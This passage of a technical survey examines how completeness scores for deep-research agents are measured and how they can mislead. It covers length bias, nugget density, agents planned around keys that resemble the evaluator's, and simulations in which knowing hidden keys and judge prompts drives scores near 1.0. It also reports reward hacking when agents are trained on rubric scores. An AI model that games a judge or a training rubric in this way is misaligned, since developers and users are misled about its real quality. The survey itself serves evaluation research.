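| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 3 |

Most tasks show little correlation between length and quality scores in either direction. Each task's correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 16 reports, and it would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the overall pattern supports the conclusion that longer reports didn't generally get higher quality scores.

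That conclusion doesn't contradict RubricAtlas, because DEER's quality score doesn't measure completeness alone. It averages five dimensions (fulfilment of the request, soundness of analysis, structure, style and ethics), and completeness is only one part of the first. Extra length could help a report cover more points while weakening its structure, so the average might hardly change.

RubricAtlas also accounts for differences between agents, whereas the DEER correlations compare reports from 16 very different systems. In DEER, reasoning models without web search generally got higher quality scores than the systems that searched. If the searching systems also wrote longer reports, their lower scores could hide a benefit from length within each system. Han and colleagues' analysis doesn't separate the effect of length from differences between systems.

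The length analysis also excludes two dimensions of the full DEER score that concern external information. One of them includes a measure that counts the claims that have support or need none, and adds roughly one point for every 15 such claims, up to a maximum of ten. A report with 50 such claims gets 4 points, and one with 100 gets 7. This measure rewards length by design, even if the judge has no preference for long text.

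### When a strong correlation is not a bias

Lin's results show why a strong correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. Six model configurations answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six graded the answers with rubrics. Within a question, longer answers usually scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge.

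The configurations that wrote longer answers did not score clearly higher overall, which suggests that the judges were not simply rewarding length. The three Claude configurations wrote about 520 characters per answer and the three GPT configurations about 230, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. At the highest reasoning effort, the GPT answers scored 0.055 higher than the Claude answers, although they were less than half as long.

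Lin concludes that, among answers to the same question, longer ones tend to meet more of the rubric. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't confirm it by counting the criteria each answer met. A median can also hide a few questions on which the long answers did badly, which may explain why the correlation is strong but the averages are nearly equal. The answers were short and no person graded them, so the study gives little evidence about how judges grade reports of several thousand words.

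### Asking agents for shorter reports

*DRBench Pro* compares agents before and after an instruction to write to a common length. It first tested 16 agents without that instruction. Perplexity's deep-research agent wrote nearly 9,000 words per report and came sixth for overall coverage, while Grok 4.5 came second with about 1,700 words.

Length and coverage matched much more closely among seven models that used the same research program and the same copy of Wikipedia. The models that wrote more also covered more, except that two of them tied. The developers then ran these seven again on 24 of the tasks, asking for 1,200 words:

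| Model | Words before | Words after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 1,198 | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 1,496 | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 1,350 | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 1,225 | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 1,239 | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 1,163 | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 1,035 | 32.1% | 34.0% |

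When Qwen3.8 Max wrote about half as much, its score fell by 5.8 percentage points, which left it just behind GLM. Its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from about 12 points to 5 when both wrote around 1,200 words, so length may explain much of the original gap.

Longer reports did not always cover more. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more than before and covered slightly less, while Gemma wrote 61% more and gained only 1.9 points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there were only 24 tasks and the models did new research and wrote a new report for each. Because the content changed along with the length, the experiment shows how the models responded to a target length, but not how a judge scores the same content in fewer words.

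### Word limits

A word limit, such as the 400 words that TREC allowed in 2024 and 2025, prevents an agent from gaining an advantage by writing far more than other agents. It also reflects the needs of readers with limited time. But it changes the task, because an agent must decide what to leave out. For this reason, *DRBench Pro* has no limit in its main test.

A length limit can also make a complete answer impossible. If the ten points about lead pipes take at least 600 words to explain properly, a 400-word answer must omit some of them or reduce them to vague phrases. Low recall may then be due more to the limit than to the agent.

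Agents don't always keep to a target length either. GLM, which had the highest coverage in the shorter test, wrote 25% more than the developers asked for. An evaluator could cut off every report at the limit, but this would penalise an agent for putting an important warning near the end.

### Nugget density

Another remedy is to measure nugget density, the number of covered nuggets divided by the number of sentences in the answer. Suppose two agents answer the question about lead pipes, for which the key has ten points:

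| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Points covered | 8 | 6 |
| Sentences | 40 | 15 |
| Recall | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Density | 8/40 = 0.20 | 6/15 = 0.40 |

Answer A has higher recall and answer B has higher density, but which is more useful depends on what A's two additional points are. If they are who pays for private pipe and the rise in lead levels during the work, the 25 extra sentences are probably worth the council's time. If they are when the town laid the pipes and what neighbouring towns did, B may be the better answer.

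Density is a poor target on its own. A one-sentence answer with one listed point would have a density of 1.00, although it leaves out nine-tenths of the key. Answer A could also match B's density by joining its sentences in pairs, since 8/20 = 0.40. Counting words instead of sentences would prevent answers from raising their density by joining sentences.

A more serious problem is that density penalises important content the key doesn't list. If answer B added three sentences warning about brass taps, its recall would stay at 0.60, but its density would drop from 0.40 to 6/18 = 0.33. It is therefore safer to report density beside recall than to use it to choose the best answer.

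### Comparing reports of similar length

An evaluator can also control for length by comparing only reports of similar length. Wang and colleagues found 1,607 pairs in which two agents' reports on the same task differed in length by no more than 20%. Claude, which led the main ranking, won 52% of its pairs, while Doubao won 54% and GLM 60%. These rates are too close to rank the three agents.

Matching needs no assumption about how much each extra word should raise a score, but it kept only about 36% of the 4,410 possible pairs from ten agents and 98 tasks. The remaining pairs may also be unusual. Claude wrote the longest reports on average, so its matched reports were probably either shorter than usual for Claude or compared with unusually long reports from other agents. The matched result therefore covers a different set of reports from the main ranking.

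### Adjusting scores for length

Regression estimates what the scores would have been at equal length, without discarding any reports. An earlier use of this approach is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compare chatbots. It estimates how much a difference in length affects a judge's choice between two answers, then calculates how often each chatbot would win if the answers were equally long.

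When Wang and colleagues used regression to adjust their scores for length, Claude stayed first under both judges. Kendall's tau between the adjusted and original rankings was 0.73 with the DeepSeek judge and 0.87 with the GPT judge. Claude lost its lead in the matched comparison, and Wang and colleagues don't treat either method's ranking as the single correct one.

Regression removes deserved credit along with undeserved credit. With the DeepSeek slope, an agent that writes twice as much as another loses 6.4 points relative to it in the adjustment, whether the additional text is filler or a comparison that the other agent omitted. This is less of a problem when an evaluator wants to know which chatbot gives better replies regardless of length. But a completeness score is supposed to reward additional content, which usually takes more words. An adjusted score is therefore useful for checking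 whether a ranking depends on length, but it no longer measures how much of the key an answer covered.

### Penalising surplus text

A rubric can instead include a criterion that subtracts points for text the reader doesn't need. Similarly, the answer-precision measure in ScholarQA-CS2 falls when the judge flags paragraphs as irrelevant. This approach penalizes filler without penalizing long answers that are useful.

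The penalty should increase with the amount of surplus text. A single yes-or-no criterion deducts the same for two unnecessary paragraphs as for 20, so it does nothing to discourage further padding once the points are lost. Penalizing each surplus paragraph avoids this but gives the judge more opportunities to make mistakes.

The judge must also decide which text is surplus, and it might do this by checking the text against the answer key. It could then wrongly flag a section on brass taps as a digression because the section matches none of the key's points about lead pipes. The criterion should therefore penalise only repetition and material that doesn't help answer the question, and should state that a paragraph can be useful even if it matches nothing in the key. If the judge has to quote each passage it penalises, a person can catch such mistakes before the report loses points.

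## What happens when systems are built to match the answer key

A deep-research agent can raise its completeness score by padding its report, but it can gain more by predicting what the answer key contains and planning the report around those points. Developers can build such an agent without intending to cheat, because listing the important points before writing is a sensible way to avoid leaving any out. But the agent's list may resemble the evaluator's only because similar language models wrote both.

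An evaluation is circular when a system produces its answers with the same method the evaluator uses to score them. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, gives the example of BM25, a standard keyword-search program. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the first 20 that BM25 returned, BM25 would get a perfect score even if those documents were useless.

With answer keys, the circularity is usually partial. Suppose 20 points about lead pipes matter to the town council, and an agent's report contains 12 of them, so its real coverage is 0.60. The evaluator's key lists ten of the 20. If those ten were chosen at random, the report will contain about six of them and score about 0.60, which is a fair estimate. If similar models wrote the agent's plan and the key, the same report might contain nine of the ten and score 0.90, even though it still leaves out eight of the 20 points.

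### Systems that write their own nuggets

Two systems, GINGER and Crucible, build their reports from nuggets. GINGER copies short passages from retrieved documents, groups them by subject and summarises the most relevant groups. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible, which writes its nuggets as questions with answers. It keeps the best 20 questions and, for each one, condenses a passage that answers it into a cited sentence. Those sentences make up the report.

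When Auto-ARGUE checked reports for requests from NeuCLIR's 2024 pilot against human-written nuggets, Crucible had a nugget recall of 0.584 and GINGER 0.230. BulletPoints, a system that extracts and groups facts without first writing questions, reached 0.508. So planning around nuggets doesn't guarantee high recall, and a system can do well without a list of questions. Crucible's developers had worked closely with the people behind NeuCLIR and Auto-ARGUE, while GINGER was designed for another track. Some of Crucible's lead may come from its developers' familiarity with the test.

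Dietz and Yang write in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* that Crucible originally took its nuggets from DoGMaTiQ, which also writes answer keys. An evaluator who scored Crucible with DoGMaTiQ would be checking the reports against something close to their own outline. Reports planned with Llama's nuggets had a milder advantage of the same kind when scored against Llama's key.

Human-written keys are harder to predict. Dietz and Yang entered three versions of Crucible in a 2026 challenge that used RAGTIME's report requests and manual nuggets. The versions covered 43% to 47% of the nuggets. One used questions that a model wrote from its own knowledge, without access to documents or other systems' answers. It covered 45%, slightly more than a comparable version whose questions came from comparing other systems' reports.

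A sentence that answers one question often answers another, so these figures don't mean that the model predicted nearly half of the assessors' questions. In one example, Crucible generated a question about how many lawsuits Bayer had lost over its weedkiller Roundup, and the resulting sentence also answered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits alleged. But the model did sometimes predict an assessors' question, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff.

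### What a system gains from knowing the key

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz et al. tested how much Crucible's scores could rise if it had information that evaluators normally keep secret. They used 19 NeuCLIR report requests. The answer key for each had 10 to 20 nuggets, which assessors had written after reading the relevant documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian. The assessors had no help from a language model, whereas a language model writes Crucible's usual nugget list. Auto-ARGUE scored the reports using the same Llama model that Crucible used to write them.

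The table shows changes relative to ordinary Crucible for short, medium and long reports. "Relevant sentences" is the share of sentences that contain a listed nugget.

| What Crucible knew | Effect on its scores |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations | Citation support rose by 18% to 20% |
| The judge's prompt for checking nuggets | Nugget density rose by 11% to 140% and relevant sentences by 3% to 7%, but recall usually fell |
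| The exact nuggets | Recall rose by 44% to 59% |
| The exact nuggets and the judge's prompts | Recall, density, relevant sentences and citation support reached 0.97 to 0.99 |

The percentages are relative, so a recall of 0.60 that rises by 50% becomes 0.90. Access to the prompts alone did little to improve completeness, because Crucible used them only to remove sentences.

Dietz et al. simulated exact knowledge of the nuggets by replacing Crucible's own list with the assessors' list. No system had predicted the full list, so the results give an upper limit on what a system could gain by guessing, and a real system would usually gain much less. On fresh RAGTIME topics in 2025, better self-written nuggets raised Crucible's recall from 0.27 to 0.33.

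The higher recall in the simulation is partly real. People wrote the nuggets, so a report that contains more of them probably includes more of what the assessors wanted. But the score no longer gives a fair estimate of how much the report covers beyond the key. If the agent in the lead-pipe example had the evaluator's ten points and wrote about nothing else, it would score 1.00 but cover only ten of the 20 points that matter. The earlier report covered 12 of the 20 but might have scored only 0.60.

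Dietz et al. also read two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from ordinary Crucible and one from the version that knew both the nuggets and the prompts, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. The ordinary report gave a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements. The other identified the parties more clearly, and one team member found its citations more faithful. Two reports are a tiny sample, but if near-perfect scores had meant a far more complete report, the team would probably have agreed on which was better.

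Citation scores from 2025 raise a similar doubt. In RAGTIME, Crucible's citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99 when it screened its own citations with a check that Auto-ARGUE also used for scoring. All the versions that did this scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the TREC RAG track, where people checked the citations, different versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80, a much wider spread. But the two tracks had different topics and slightly different citation measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the automatic gain was false.

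### Real gains from a judge that stops working

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, found both real improvement and circularity in the same experiment. They tested how well systems rank passages by relevance, rather than how well they cover nuggets. Their judge was UMBRELA, the program that graded passages for TREC's 2024 RAG track.

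They then simulated what would happen if every system adopted the judge. They sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the re-sorted runs twice, once with those grades and once with human ones.

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, after every run used the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
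| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Dietz et al. describe this as a fall from 0.89 to 0.63, but the first figure is the original tau for all 75 runs and the second covers only the top 60. For the top 60 alone, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63, which is still a large drop. Among the top ten, a tau of 0.38 means the human and automatic rankings disagreed on about 14 of the 45 pairs. Clarke and Dietz give no earlier figure for those ten. Agreement among the top 20 was already poor and fell only a little further, so circularity probably explains only part of the low figure for the top ten.

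Sorting by the judge's grades consistently improved the runs by human standards too, but the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement. Twelve of the new runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. These runs had become nearly equal by human standards, which would make them harder for any judge to rank. The human grades also covered just 27 queries, so some of the disagreement at the top may be due to chance.

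Actual submissions to the track followed the same pattern. One group designed a run around a model's relevance judgements, and it came fifth in the automatic ranking but 28th in the human one. The group also used a model's judgements to reorder the track's baseline run, which did improve it, moving it from ninth to fourth in the human ranking.

An agent that checks its draft for missing points would probably affect completeness scores in a similar way. Its reports might become more complete, but because the evaluator uses much the same check, the scores might no longer distinguish the most complete of the best reports.

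### Training agents on rubric scores

Developers can also train a system on a completeness score. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose training reward uses the same weighted formula as the ResearchRubrics score. This makes the score a target, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists this law and circularity among the main threats to evaluation with language models. Higher scores on the training rubrics are therefore weak evidence of better coverage unless scores also rise under criteria or judges that weren't used in training.

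There is some evidence that training with rubrics improves coverage on criteria from outside the training. Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 requests, with rubrics that GPT-5 wrote after researching each subject. They then tested it on two benchmarks that have their own criteria. The trained model led in coverage on ResearchQA and beat the best rival small model by 3.2 points on DeepResearch Bench. The rivals included the original Qwen3-8B, so the training as a whole improved coverage on outside criteria. But the training also included an earlier stage without rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rubrics' effect.

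Mei and colleagues also had the model write the rubrics for its own training. The first round improved its results on reasoning tests but made it worse at research tasks, and later rounds recovered much of the loss. A team that looked only at the model's scores on its own rubrics could have missed this.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares rubrics from several sources by using them to train the same underlying research agent. The agent scored highest on every quality in DeepResearch Bench, including comprehensiveness, when the rubrics came from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. It scored lower with general human-written rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. This suggests that the choice of training rubrics affects coverage on a separate benchmark, but a model judge still assigns that benchmark's scores.

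Studies of medical answers are less encouraging, though such answers differ greatly from research reports. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubrics raised coverage in clinical consultations by 5 points. But appropriateness, measured with physicians' criteria kept out of training, fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. When model judges compared answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and another in nearly all.

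*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Three frontier models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper attributes this to faults the rubric didn't cover, such as irrelevant or imprecise text. This suggests that coverage can rise while the answer as a whole gets worse. However, judges without a rubric are poor at noticing omissions, so they may have given the trained model too little credit for covering more.

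### Hidden keys and second judges

Dietz et al. warn that publishing nuggets and judges' prompts carries a significant risk. Keeping the answer key secret stops developers from copying it or training on it, but a system can still guess points it has never seen, and outsiders can't check the key for gaps.

Dietz therefore recommends human-written keys that a language model couldn't reproduce, but concedes that such keys are increasingly hard for people to write. Evaluators also shouldn't take this too far, because a key made up only of points that models rarely produce would make most reports look less complete than they are.

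A second judge from another company can catch answers that benefit from the first judge's mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the one used in training with a DeepSeek judge. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, the first judge accepted answers that the DeepSeek judge rejected. After training, that share rose to nearly half. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a similar comparison during training, but warns that even a stronger second judge may be wrong.

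*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that models from different companies also share training data. Developers can train a system to satisfy several judges at once, and a second judge does not help with gaps in the answer key.

### Blinded tests of judges

TREC Auto-Judge, a new track in 2026, tests the judges rather than the systems that write reports. The organisers collect reports from other TREC tracks and remove the teams' names so that developers of judges cannot favour a team they know (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-Judge*). Developers must score the reports with their judges before they can see the human assessments, which prevents them from adjusting the judges to fit those results.

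For the 2026 test, the TREC Auto-Judge organisers released the reports on 26 August and set a deadline of 14 October. They will compare the judges with human assessors after the TREC conference. They plan to add deliberate attacks in a later year to see which judges withstand them, according to *TREC Auto-Judge*, the track proposal by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues.

A pilot with reports from 2025 shows that blinding doesn't remove every connection between a judge and the reference scores. Farzi and colleagues had UMBRELA grade whole answers, using either a Llama or a Qwen model. In the RAG track, Qwen matched the official ranking by vital nuggets slightly better than Llama did (tau of 0.507 against 0.486). In RAGTIME, Llama matched the official ranking by nugget coverage slightly better (0.691 against 0.673). Farzi and colleagues don't find Llama's advantage in RAGTIME surprising, because Auto-ARGUE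 had produced the official scores there with another Llama model. The gaps are small, but they illustrate how partly automatic reference scores can favour a related judge.

Blinding also can't ensure that a topic is new to the models. Farzi and colleagues note that organisers may take topics from search logs that a model has already learned from. A judge that does well one year may do badly the next if more report-writing systems start using it, so Dietz argues that evaluators need to repeat the comparison with fresh human judgements each cycle.

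### What human checks can miss

Dietz considers human judgement the one safeguard that developers can't build into a system the way they can build in a model judge. But developers can train on past judgements, so this protection lasts only as long as evaluators keep asking people to assess new reports.

Human checks are expensive, and a small sample may not include the questions on which a system has learned to match the key. People can also disagree about which report is more complete, as Dietz et al. did. Checking the judge's verdicts won't reveal gaps in the key, so for some questions a specialist should list the important points before seeing the key or any of the reports. A report that contains nearly all the key's points but far fewer of the specialist's has probably benefited from a predictable key.

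## How well scores agree with experts' view of coverage

Developers usually defend a completeness score by reporting that it agrees with people. That claim can refer to any of four comparisons, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| What agrees | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on single criteria | The judge can tell whether an answer contains a listed point | Whether the key lists the right points |
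| A judge's ranking of systems and people's ranking with the same key | The judge can replace people for comparing systems | Whether any one answer's score is right |
| Scores from the key and experts' ratings of coverage made without it | The score reflects what experts mean by coverage | Points that the experts also overlook |
| Scores and readers' choices between two answers | Readers tend to like answers that cover more | Whether coverage was the reason for the choice |

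In the lead-pipe example, a judge could match people's verdicts on all ten points, and rank the agents exactly as people using the same key would, even though the key omits the brass taps. A plumbing specialist who rated the reports without the key might notice the omission, but a councillor choosing between two reports might pick the one with the clearer layout. The 90% agreement between models and analysts in *FinResearchBench II* was measured on single criteria, so it doesn't show whether those criteria cover the subject.

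### Why a ranking can be right when single scores are wrong

AutoNuggetizer agreed with human scoring much better on whole runs (tau 0.887) than on single queries (0.490). Averaging can explain the difference. If a judge's score for an answer is typically off by 0.20 in either direction, and its errors on different questions are unrelated, the errors partly cancel in the mean. The typical error of the mean is the typical error for one answer divided by the square root of the number of questions, so with 50 questions it is 0.20/√50, or about 0.03.

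If two agents' answers deserve 0.70 and 0.60 on every question and the errors follow a bell curve, the worse answer gets the higher score on about 36% of questions. Over 50 questions, the difference between the agents' means has a typical error of 0.04, so the worse agent has less than a 1% chance of getting the higher mean. The evaluator can therefore rely on the ranking, even though a council with one report can't rely on that report's score.

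Adding questions doesn't reduce a bias that affects every question. If the judge adds 0.15 to each of the second agent's answers because it accepts that agent's vague phrasing, the agent averages 0.75 and beats the better one, whether the test has 50 questions or 5,000. If the judge adds 0.15 to both agents' answers, the ranking stays the same but both scores are too high. Agents built around a judge can create the first kind of bias, which may partly explain why agreement with human rankings fell in Clarke and Dietz's simulation.

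### How DRBench Pro turns a tree into a score

*DRBench Pro* compares its scores with people's ratings of whole reports. Its answer keys come from Wikipedia. A program follows links up to three steps from one article, and a language model writes a criterion for each link the program keeps. In the key for roguelike video games, one criterion is about the game Rogue, which gave the genre its name. A criterion below it is about Rogue's rule that a dead character stays dead, and one below that is about players who copied their saved games to get round the rule.

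Each case has ten main branches and about 306 criteria, of which about 246 are three steps from the starting article. Flat coverage, the share of all criteria that a report meets, therefore depends mostly on fine details. The developers' own scores account for each criterion's position in the tree.

The breadth score is the average value of the ten main branches. A criterion with no branches below it is worth 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For every other branch, 60% of the value comes from the criterion at its head and 40% from the average value of the branches directly below.

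The depth score gives 25% of the weight to the criterion at the head of a branch and 75% to the criteria below it. If a report misses the head criterion, the criteria below it count for a quarter less. When the depth score combines several branches, the best one has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so a report needs both to score well.

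A small key for the lead-pipe question shows the effect. One branch starts with what the work costs and leads to two details, who pays for private pipe and what another town paid. The other starts with how the work affects health and leads to the rise in lead levels and the need for filters. Three reports each meet three of the six criteria:

| What the report contains | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
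|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about cost, nothing about health | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Both general points and one detail about cost | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Both details about cost and one about health, but neither general point | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The last score looks harsh, because a council may need the details more than the general points. The tree records how Wikipedia's articles link to each other, and a link's distance from the starting article is a poor measure of its importance to a reader. In a full-sized tree, a typical criterion at the third step contributes 0.0006 to the breadth score, compared with 0.003 for flat coverage. A warning like the one about brass taps would hardly affect the breadth score if it were at that step.

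### How the scores compare with people's ratings

To test these scores, *DRBench Pro* collected ratings of 72 reports that six agents had written on 12 subjects. For each subject, three annotators rated all six reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. They didn't know which agent had written each report, its automatic scores or the other annotators' ratings.

The table shows how well several scores correlated with the annotators' average ratings. The developers calculated each correlation across the six reports on a subject, then averaged the results over the 12 subjects.

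| Rating | Score compared with it | Spearman | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Flat coverage | 0.597 | 0.508 |
| Overall quality | Average of the coverage at each of the three steps | 0.718 | 0.615 |
| Overall quality | Overall tree score | 0.833 | 0.751 |
| Breadth | Share of main branches with any criterion met | 0.592 | 0.533 |
| Breadth | Share of the ten first-step criteria met | 0.714 | 0.643 |
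| Breadth | Tree breadth | 0.777 | 0.696 |
| Depth | Share of third-step criteria met | 0.575 | 0.488 |
| Depth | Tree depth | 0.813 | 0.727 |

Six reports make 15 pairs. Ignoring ties, flat coverage ordered about four of the 15 pairs differently from the annotators, and the overall tree score ordered about two differently.

All these scores use the same verdicts on the same reports, so flat coverage did worse because of how it adds up the verdicts, not because of the judge. About half of the improvement in the Spearman correlation came from giving the three steps equal weight, which stops the 246 finest details from dominating. A reader who marks a long report out of ten probably notices which main subjects it covers more than how many small facts it includes. That would also explain why just ten first-step criteria were enough to track the breadth ratings fairly well, although they left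 16% of pairs tied.

The result is good evidence that the share of points covered can summarize coverage poorly when a key has hundreds of points, but it is weaker evidence for this particular formula. The exact correlations are uncertain with only 12 subjects, and a formula with four adjustable weights needs a test on ratings collected after its designers set the weights. Moderate changes to the weights barely affected how the benchmark ranked its 16 agents, but that doesn't test whether the scores would match new ratings equally well.

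The ratings are also an imperfect standard for completeness. The often-quoted contrast between 0.597 and 0.833 concerns overall quality, which includes more than coverage, so the breadth and depth ratings are more relevant to completeness. The annotators had PhD-level training, but the benchmark's subjects range from the Taiping Rebellion to kabaddi, and the protocol doesn't describe matching annotators to subjects they knew. It also doesn't list the answer key among the things hidden from them. If they had seen the key, their ratings would be less independent of it.

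### Two verdicts or three

*DRBench Pro* also tested its judges on individual criteria, using 3,695 verdicts on 12 reports. Two people labelled each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841. The table shows macro F1, the agreement measure Sharma and colleagues used for ResearchRubrics.

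| Judge | Two verdicts | Three verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.087 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.122 |

As in ResearchRubrics, some of the higher two-way agreement comes from relabelling partial verdicts as "not satisfied". The comparison still helps in choosing a judge, because DeepSeek is a better choice than Qwen with two verdicts and a worse one with three. DeepSeek's large drop in agreement with three verdicts suggests that it applies "partially satisfied" differently from the annotators, which matters only if partial credit counts.

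Gemini's 0.893 is well above the 0.76 that the same model reached on ResearchRubrics. Each criterion here concerns a single documented relation between two things, which is probably easier to check than whether a report makes "blanket claims". But flat coverage correlated at only 0.597 with the overall ratings, so accurate judging of single criteria doesn't guarantee a score that matches people's view of the whole report.

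### Asking people to approve the judge's verdicts

An easier way to check a judge is to show people its verdicts and ask whether they accept them. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this check to support its evaluation of a research agent. The judge followed RACE, the *DeepResearch Bench* method that compares each report with a reference.

One study used ten reports, five by its own agent and five by OpenAI's, with 254 criteria in total. Five people with research experience read each report and its reference with the names removed. They also saw the judge's score and reasons for each criterion, and marked each verdict "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They accepted 1,238 of 1,270 verdicts, or 97.5%.

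Seeing the judge's score first can anchor annotators, as can happen when assessors edit a model's draft key. An annotator who might have given a 6 when working alone has to find a reason to reject an 8 that comes with a fluent explanation. "Reasonable" also covers a range of scores, so someone who would have given a 7 can accept an 8. The study had no group that scored the reports before seeing the judge's verdicts, so it can't show how much anchoring occurred.

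The annotators almost never agreed on which verdicts were wrong, which adds to the doubt. The 32 rejections fell on 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of them only one of the five annotators objected. If each annotator had rejected 2.5% of verdicts at random, all five would have accepted the verdicts on about 88% of the criteria, close to the actual 88.6%. Shi and colleagues report an agreement of 0.95 among annotators on Gwet's AC1, but this is high largely because the annotators answered "reasonable" nearly every time.

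The judge may have made few mistakes. To help check this, the researchers could change some scores by several points, write matching reasons and count how many of the altered scores the annotators rejected. RACE's 71.3% agreement with experts who scored reports on their own measures something different, but it is a better guide to whether the judge reaches the conclusions experts would reach unaided.

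LongJudgeBench, which also has independent expert scores, contains examples of model-judge mistakes that an annotator might let through. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst without knowing the molecule's orientation. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, explained the software at length but had only a few sentences on orientation. A model judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, Chen and colleagues found that a judge had confused two streaming technologies with similar names. It gave 8.85 to a report about the wrong one, while the human score was 5.37.

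An annotator who first read the judge's praise for the catalyst report's thoroughness might well have called the score of 9.26 reasonable. A checklist item on whether the report explains what to do when the orientation is unknown would have directed the judge to the missing part.

### Nugget scores and users' votes

In Search Arena, members of the public put a question to two unnamed search-based systems and vote for the better answer. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) ran AutoNuggetizer on 5,103 of these comparisons to see whether users preferred the answer with the higher nugget score. They counted vital and okay nuggets equally and included partial support, because the strict vital score left too little to compare when a question had few nuggets. They called a comparison a tie if the two scores differed by 0.07 or less.

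GPT-4.1 was also asked to choose the better answer directly, without nuggets. The table covers the 3,475 comparisons in which users picked a winner, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Compared with the user's choice | Nugget score | GPT-4.1's direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 66% |
| Tie | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite winner | 24% | 32% |
| Same winner, leaving out ties | 70% | 68% |

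When they named a winner, GPT-4.1 and the nugget score were about equally likely to match the user. GPT-4.1 appears to agree with users more often overall, mainly because it hardly ever declared a tie. The nugget score has the advantage of showing developers which points the losing answer lacked.

A match in 70% of cases is clearly better than guessing and supports the idea that people tend to prefer answers with more of the relevant facts. Other qualities could still have a large influence, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues mention fluency, organisation, tables and how an answer presents its citations.

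Some disagreements came from ambiguous questions. One user typed only "Potatoes". An answer about the potato's history and nutritional value got the higher nugget score, but the user preferred one about varieties and cooking methods. Both answers were relevant, and no key could have shown which kind of information this user wanted. Users preferred the lower-scoring answer in 19% of comparisons for ambiguous questions and 15% for those that needed a lot of knowledge. That difference is small, and the ambiguous group had only 196 questions.

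This is weak evidence about coverage of the subject, because the nuggets came partly from the two answers. When the researchers left out the web pages and took nuggets only from the answers, agreement with users hardly changed. In that case, the score measures how much of the two answers' combined content each one contains, so a point that both omit can't count against either. A longer answer can also supply more of the nuggets used to score it. The researchers chose the 0.07 threshold using the same votes, although this affects the number of ties more than which answer scores higher.

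The voters were ordinary users, who may not know what an answer has left out, so a vote for a pleasant but incomplete answer doesn't prove that the nugget score mismeasured coverage. Coverage and preference can differ, as they did in 2026 when TREC's assessors preferred a run that covered slightly fewer vital points.

### When experts vote on coverage separately

A single vote for the better answer doesn't show how much coverage contributed to the choice. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected separate votes on five criteria for each pair of literature reviews: coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. The 105 voters had experience of writing AI papers, and the organisers matched them to topics they knew. They voted without knowing who or what had written each draft. For coverage, they chose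 the draft that cited "a more complete set of relevant papers with fewer omissions".

The organisers turned about 3,000 sets of votes into Elo-style ratings, as in chess, where a higher number means that a system tends to win. Some of the ratings show how far coverage and usefulness can diverge:

| Author of the drafts | Coverage | Structure | Research suggestions | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
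| Human experts | 1787 | 1503 | 1522 | 1669 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 1633 | 1322 | 1273 | 1449 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 863 | 1125 | 1178 | 1117 |
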